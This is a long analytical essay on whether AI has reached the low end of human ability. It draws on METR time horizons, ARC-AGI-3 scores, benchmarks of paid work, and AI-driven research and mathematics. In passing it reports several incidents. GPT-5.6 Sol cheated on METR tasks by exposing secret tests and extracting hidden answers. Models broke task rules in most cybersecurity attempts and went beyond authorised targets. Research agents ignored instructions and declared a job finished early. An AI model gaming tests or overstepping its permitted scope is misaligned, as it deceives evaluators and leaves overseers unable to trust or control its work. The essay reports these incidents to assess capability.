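METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving the same model an 80% horizon of about four hours. Two points are enough to draw the curve, and these two happen to give a very simple one:

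odds of success = 16 hours ÷ length of the task

The odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a four-hour task and 16 to 1 (94%) on a one-hour task. The chance of success reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. These figures are rough because 16 hours is a minimum and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

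*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) attributed agents' failures mostly to poor reliability. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any one of them. But reliability can't be the whole explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a roughly even chance of completing tasks of that length. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about one task in 32 would have come out the same way six times in a row. GPT-5 must therefore have lacked something required by the tasks it always failed.

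Yudkowsky would have counted these tasks as evidence of intelligence, since finishing one means hitting a small target in a large space, but not of generality, because nearly all of them involve computers and code. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The village idiot would fail almost every task in the software suite, however short, so the chart can't show when AI passed him.

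### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

The tasks in METR's original suite took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR therefore warns that estimates above 16 hours from its current suite are unreliable.

Cheating makes a model's horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

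| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the other leading models.

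The cheating shows disobedience more than a lack of intelligence. A model that works out how a program will mark its work, and then steals the answers, is closer to Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov kicking Deep Blue off the table than to Deep Blue playing chess. The people who proposed the ladder would probably have counted this as ability, but it would still leave an employer without usable work.

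Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

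Models did worse on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which probably explains much of the difference. These look like failures of judgment, but the village idiot couldn't design a useful test of AI either, so they are evidence that AI has not passed the highest human rung, which the critics already believe.

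### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is probably the best existing test of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom meant by generality. The player faces a turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and require no knowledge beyond basic notions that people acquire very young, such as the idea of an object. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

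ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so players who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline. ARC Prize scores an AI partly on how few actions it uses, because the number of actions shows how much experience it needed to understand the game.

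*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI systems scored below 1% on its benchmark in March. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between them. This harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model keep only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories so the model can keep using them.

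| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored almost as well with no extra reasoning as with a great deal, so most of its failures on the standard harness were due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six when it could keep its reasoning. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, a model that looked far below human level already had most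 of the necessary ability.

Critics of OpenAI's announcement were right to object to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did. Sol got its score on the standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected its own coverage for making the same comparison.

A person playing the game remembers what he was thinking two minutes ago, but Astra on the standard harness loses its earlier reasoning and has to work from its own notes. ARC Prize defends that harness by arguing that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a reasonable standard for general AI, but it is stricter than anyone would apply to the village idiot. The harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with the lowest human level, and it doesn't tell the model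 the rules of any game.

On that harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline is the median player who finished, so Astra did better than a typical person, and therefore better than the least able adult. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency even after AI could solve the games.

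Yudkowsky's 2008 definition also divides by the resources used, and on that measure people are still far ahead. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed, and estimates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra is likely to become cheaper to run.

ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. When it released the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention.

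A defender of the ladder could also object that ARC Prize has published some of the games, so developers know the style and can train on thousands like them. The scored games differ from the public ones, but under Chollet's definition of intelligence, Astra's success would count for less if it had practised heavily on similar games. Outsiders can't tell how much it practised.

Even with that discount, the result considerably weakens the defence that AI has not reached this capability. Yudkowsky's tiger could not cope with poisoned meat, but Astra worked out the games' unknown rules, often by writing them down in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built small programs for each game, such as one to solve the maze and another to track the patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that trial as a test of the model and its tools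 together.

### Whole jobs

People got through about nine of these games in a 90-minute session, and the rules don't change. Several groups have tried to test AI systems on paid work instead.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept their work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That was in October 2025, almost a year before GPT-6 Astra, so the score is weak evidence about current models. Many of the projects involved design, video or sound, where an agent has to see or hear what it has made before it can correct it. Some of the failures may therefore reflect missing tools and poor perception more than poor reasoning. The prediction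 would cover such work, since Yudkowsky included musical talent among the products of the brain, but the study compares AI with freelancers whose clients paid for the work.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. Most of its tasks require carrying information between programs or websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes 108 tasks based on professional work. An agent needs more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of the test.

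The extra steps matter because small error rates compound. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and fails the job if it makes any mistake, will finish 74% of 30-step jobs but only 8% of 250-step jobs. Real agents, like people, can notice and undo some mistakes, so they should do better than this. The benchmark has one score for finishing the whole job and another for the parts completed, which helps to separate an agent that made a single mistake near the end from one that got the task wrong from the start.

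An agent's tools also affect its results. Most of the main agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 only click and type on the screen as a person would. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can also run typed commands on the same machine, so it can search files without opening each one. When a job requires the user's permission or a missing fact, a simulated user supplies it, so agents aren't penalized for asking. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer-use model at launch, but that compares Astra with other models, not with office workers.

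SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a harder test in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) covers eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law. Each task has a limit of eight hours, and in finance the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

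Models failed in GDPx for different reasons. SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for some of Opus 5.5's and Astra's low scores, and Astra moves into first place without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where the filters operated. Refusals caused by a filter don't show a lack of intelligence. Models also broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants them to work unsupervised. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's own test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards.

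OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a different legal benchmark, where an invented citation earns a zero. On a test of finding and calculating figures from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, it would have been right about 91% of the time on each attempt. More likely, it always gets some questions right and often gets others wrong, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

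### How AI does at real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and require no more context than a new hire or freelancer has, whereas a long-serving employee knows the project and the people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job, because its tasks need little context, cover few fields, and have results that a program can score.

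OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its own agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

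Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that the famous charts mislead people. After allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he infers from general benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whom METR times, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take an outsider more than two and a half hours. Adjusting for the experts' speed still leaves a three- or fourfold gap.

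On METR's suite, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of around three hours, but reached 80% only at 16 minutes, about a tenth of the length. Many of their failures are therefore on short tasks, where long chains of small errors can't be the main cause. Missing context is a likelier cause, because an agent that starts afresh hasn't sat through the project's meetings and doesn't know what a vague request means, as a researcher on the project would.

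Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of the newest models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. This is good evidence that a high general score does not make a model a satisfactory colleague. But Epoch is a selective research group, and many competent workers elsewhere would not meet its standard either.

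### The weakest worker and the least able adult

These tests compare AI with good programmers, freelancers with paying clients, or Epoch's researchers, not with the worst person who still holds down the job. Even METR's professionals sometimes fail, and METR leaves their failures out when it calculates how long a task takes. So a model that fails half the time on week-long tasks may not be much worse than a weak professional, who might fail most of them.

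Contract programming is the occupation where AI most plausibly matches the weakest competent worker. METR's tasks closely resemble what a client might give an unfamiliar freelancer, with a clear specification, no history with the project, and a result that either works or doesn't. AI is faster at such tasks than the weakest people paid to do them, and can probably finish more of them. This is an inference, because these studies didn't measure the weakest programmers. It also applies only to work that comes with a clear specification. A freelancer who can't work out what a client wants will soon lose the client, and OpenAI's internal figures suggest that agents often have the same difficulty.

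In most other occupations the case for AI is weaker. METR found in March 2025 that models could not reliably do even low-skill computer work, such as being a remote executive assistant. Models have improved enormously since then, and OpenAI reports that its latest ones score well on its own test of everyday tasks. But the tasks in that test are separate errands, so it can't show whether a model could do an assistant's whole job, which includes remembering the boss's preferences for months. The commenter who doubted that AI matched the worst members of many professions therefore still seems to be right about whole jobs, though much less so than in 2025 about the tasks within them.

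The fair comparison for the least able adult is still a simple desk job, such as sorting a small firm's incoming messages for a month. Someone shows him the work on the first day and corrects him on the second. He is slow, but by the third week he knows which customers to pass to the manager without being told again.

A current agent could probably do the sorting better than he does on the first morning, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could pick up an unfamiliar rule as quickly as he could. The tests don't show whether it would still be better in the third week. Its developers freeze the model before release, so it can keep what it learns on the job only in notes or stored reasoning. Good notes may be enough for a simple job, but if the job depends on many small impressions that nobody wrote down, the agent will keep making the same mistakes.

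Yudkowsky and Bostrom would find it hard to deny that such a clerk has general intelligence, since neither made lasting memory a condition. A defender can still argue that a villager can become useful only because what he learns lasts, and that no machine without lasting learning is at his level. That is a narrower claim than the one defenders made about GPT-4, that it could not deal with unfamiliar problems at all.

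A defender of the prediction could give up the wider claim and start the count later. If AI reached the lowest human rung only when a model could learn new games as efficiently as ordinary people, the date is about September 2026, or July if the claim about Claude Opus 5 is right. By December 2026, three to five months would have passed. That is longer than the month in Yudkowsky's 2006 story, but well within the year or so that some readers took the ladder to predict. With this start date, the forecast could be proved wrong by the end of 2027. A defender who would start the count only when AI has lasting memory has no date yet, and should say in advance how long an AI would have to hold a clerk's job.

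## Whether AI systems can do original research

A clerk who sorts a firm's messages for a month shows general intelligence without discovering anything. Some defenders of the ladder from village idiot to Einstein nevertheless say AI hasn't reached the human range because it can't yet do research unaided. Whether that demand is fair depends on what they mean by research, because the word covers jobs of very different difficulty.

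| Level of research | In the barley study | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified study | Spread seaweed on twenty marked plots and weigh the grain | Most adults, once someone has shown them |
| Choosing the method | Decide how many plots to use and how to rule out better soil at one end of the field | A trained researcher |
| Choosing the question | Notice that barley near the shore grows taller, and ask whether salt explains it | An experienced researcher, or now and then an observant farmer |
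| Producing a new idea that others adopt | Assign seaweed to plots at random, as the statistician Ronald Fisher urged in the 1920s | Very few people in a generation |

The village idiot could weigh the grain in a trial, but nobody expects him to design the trial, so an AI that can't design one may still be his equal. Most of what people call research belongs in the upper half of the human range. The last row belongs at Einstein's level, since he is on the scale because other physicists took up his ideas. An AI's failures at research therefore count against premise 2 only if a dull adult would have avoided them.

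### Carrying out somebody else's plan

AI is now good at original research when the whole study happens on a computer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings from its original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. An AI program judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, though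 human interns also ask for help, so this doesn't make the name absurd.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. This ratio measures effort, not results, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had in effect quadrupled its research staff.

### Choosing a method when a score is available

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether agents could design their own methods rather than follow a plan. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with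 the other agents. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved on each test:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares from three to five tests. An agent that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing one test and ignoring the rest.

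For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good, and luck typically moved each score up or down by 3 points, the best would still look about 8 points better than it was. But the agents' gains were not just luck, because for every behaviour the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

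In a second comparison, thirty runs began from a researcher's idea and thirty from the agents' own ideas, and the two sets did about equally well. For problems of this kind, agents seem able to choose a method without human guidance.

The agents usually chose a familiar method. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the newer method did worse on sycophancy, but a similar push for novelty on power seeking produced a much better method.

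People had already done much of the thinking by deciding which ten behaviours mattered and how to score them. An agent that optimises a score does well only if someone has designed a score that measures the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too fuzzy to supervise well, so automated researchers could produce work that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

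### Choosing a method without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a score to aim for. The researchers found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers online. They gave the central question of each paper to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The papers' human authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

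One paper, on the personas that language models adopt, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data, scored 1 out of 6. Both were clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre".

The agents handled the engineering much better than people expected. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Humans intervened only to deal with a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend a deadline and ask for a rewrite of the agents' impenetrable prose. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

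The agents' early ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own first approaches. The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. The one working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. A reviewer program, running on a separate copy of the model, repeatedly rejected their drafts for many of the reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and never started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

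Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The agent failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. The weakness therefore isn't limited to one company's model.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Both models now have successors. The standard was also high, since many competent people can't get a paper into NeurIPS, and its reviewing is partly random. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. But reviewers who disagree about good papers probably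 didn't disagree much about these two.

The agents' more ordinary mistakes are better evidence of whether they have reached the village idiot's level than their poor taste in experiments, because he has no taste in experiments either. They ignored rules about how long to explore, which they had acknowledged at the start. Both exceeded a nine-page limit. One declared the job finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A slow-witted adult given two days to look around and four to write may produce nothing worth reading, but he will keep track of what day it is.

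Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents lost track of instructions when their software compressed a long history to fit the model's limited memory. If so, the cause was the same shortage of lasting memory that would hinder an agent in the clerk's job. A defender who wants to show that AI lacks something the village idiot has would do better to cite that shortage than to cite NeurIPS.

### Open problems in mathematics

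In mathematics, as with Kirgis's agents, the question is fixed in advance, but a computer can often check the answer. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. This makes mathematics the best place to see whether AI can find a method that no person has found.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the many hundreds that Paul Erdős posed, and a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a good journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1)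 solved none.

Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different software, and spent over $220,000 altogether. Astra solved five problems at least once. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. If each of those 172 attempts had even a 2% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail was about 3%. Astra could evidently solve a few of these problems quite reliably and had very little chance on the rest, at least under those conditions.

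The conditions behind the 3% score were harsh because models had to both find a proof and formalise it within a budget. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, its argument took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the 18-page argument could cite. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

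On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, from a model it had not released. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from that release. Solving a quarter of them in two months is remarkable for problems of this quality, but the figure isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because OpenAI chose its own budget and methods and Epoch's tally counts solutions by anyone, human or machine.

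Mathematicians found mistakes almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Together, these 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is low for unrefereed work, but the count includes only problems found early.

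About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he worries that some of the rest may contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, of which there are thousands, according to the company. If there were 3,000 failures alongside the 372 successes, the model succeeded about one time in nine. That would still be extraordinary, but the successes alone don't show how often the model fails.

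Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician has to check that the statement means what the original problem asked, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier batch of OpenAI results. The Lean code can also differ from the written proof. On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that their solutions can sometimes "blow up". A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, by a different argument from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models may have come up with two proofs.

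The effort behind that result was also unlike a mathematician's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous thinking. The result would count for less under Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, which divides by resources, but that discount would not matter to anyone worried about what AI can do.

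There is a dispute over how much of the work was the machine's own idea. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. A milder complaint followed ten results that OpenAI announced in August, one of which concerned soficity, a property of the algebraic structures called groups. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio, who said that two recent papers by people had already made progress on soficity and that OpenAI's publicity had overlooked them. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper itself.

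Some of the suspicion dates from October 2025, when an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that people had already published. Searching the literature well is useful, but it is a lower level of research than proving something. The Lean proofs of 2026 can't be explained as literature searches, since Bloom's 68 problems had no known solution in August.

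On this evidence, AI can choose a method for a precisely stated problem better than nearly all people, and sometimes better than all of them. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that AI has not reached the predicted capability because models only fill in forms they learned in training. Someone could keep that argument by defining the forms very broadly, but then it is unclear what the village idiot has that the model lacks.

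### Who chooses the question

In almost all the evidence about AI research, people chose the questions. Erdős posed the Erdős problems, and the human authors posed the questions that Kirgis's agents worked on. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. The first statement is better evidence that people make these decisions, because planning takes little text. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

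The October manuscripts may be an exception. Some of their questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose questions that experts consider worth a second look.

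But choosing questions well also means leaving out dull ones. A model that poses thousands of questions and publishes those it can answer has shown that it can generate questions. To show judgment, it would have to predict, before mathematicians see the answers, which ones they will care about, and nobody has tested whether a model can do this.

### Ideas that other people use

The unit-distance disproof is the clearest case so far of an AI result that affected other people's work. OpenAI published it in May 2026 and says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it has already inspired further developments. A company's claims about its own product are weak evidence, but Quanta Magazine similarly describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem, evidently the same one. The solution used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and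 within days mathematicians were using related techniques to solve other important problems.

This comes close to the sign Benson-Tilsen said would alarm him, which was mathematicians taking concepts from a model and building on them, but it isn't quite the same. Applying a known branch of mathematics to a problem where it had never worked is original, and many good careers consist mostly of such work. But the branch already existed, whereas Fisher's randomised plots and Einstein's relativity gave people new concepts to think with.

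Other people have to understand an idea before they can adopt it, and some of the October manuscripts were easier to understand than others. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI junk that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed it to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before, and Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era.

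OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, and mathematicians have had little time to judge them. OpenAI has published two of them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a thin needle in every direction, and the other is a disproof of a standard assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third is a 1,147-page argument that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct, so it is not yet evidence that AI can do original research.

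### Whether the research speeds itself up

A takeoff needs AI that can do AI research, not just mathematics, because better AI would then produce better AI. In one small example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's score on their safety audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet did a useful part of the work on a stronger model, though it was not allowed to invent training methods and the score covered only the ten behaviours in the study.

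Anthropic's overall pace has changed less than this might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic adopted.

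These two statements fit together if writing code was never most of the work. Suppose a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, and AI speeds up only some of them:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on steps AI can help with, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes those steps. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. AI that speeds up steps tenfold has to help with about 56% of the work to double the overall pace. Even if AI did half the work instantly, the pace would only double, because the other half would take people as long as before.

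OpenAI expects this to happen in practice. As agents take over more tasks, the tasks they can't do take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and computing power is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute have studied the economics of self-improving AI. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Cunningham's group separates "narrow" from "broad" abilities and works out what follows if only the narrow ones speed up. The group also wants more data on where AI is still weaker than human researchers, and the two rejected papers are such data. If choosing experiments without a score is the slow step, better coding will speed up research less and less.

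The formula also shows how AI's effect on research could grow abruptly. If AI works ten times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 50% to 60% lifts the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 2.2, while raising it from 90% to 100% lifts the speed-up from 5.3 to 10. An AI with one persistent weakness could therefore speed up research only modestly for years, then far more soon after somebody fixed that weakness. Nobody knows whether judgment about open-ended research is such a weakness or will improve gradually along with AI's other abilities.

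People have done most of the work of improving AI until now, so slow progress through the range of human ability is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve if it did most of that work itself.
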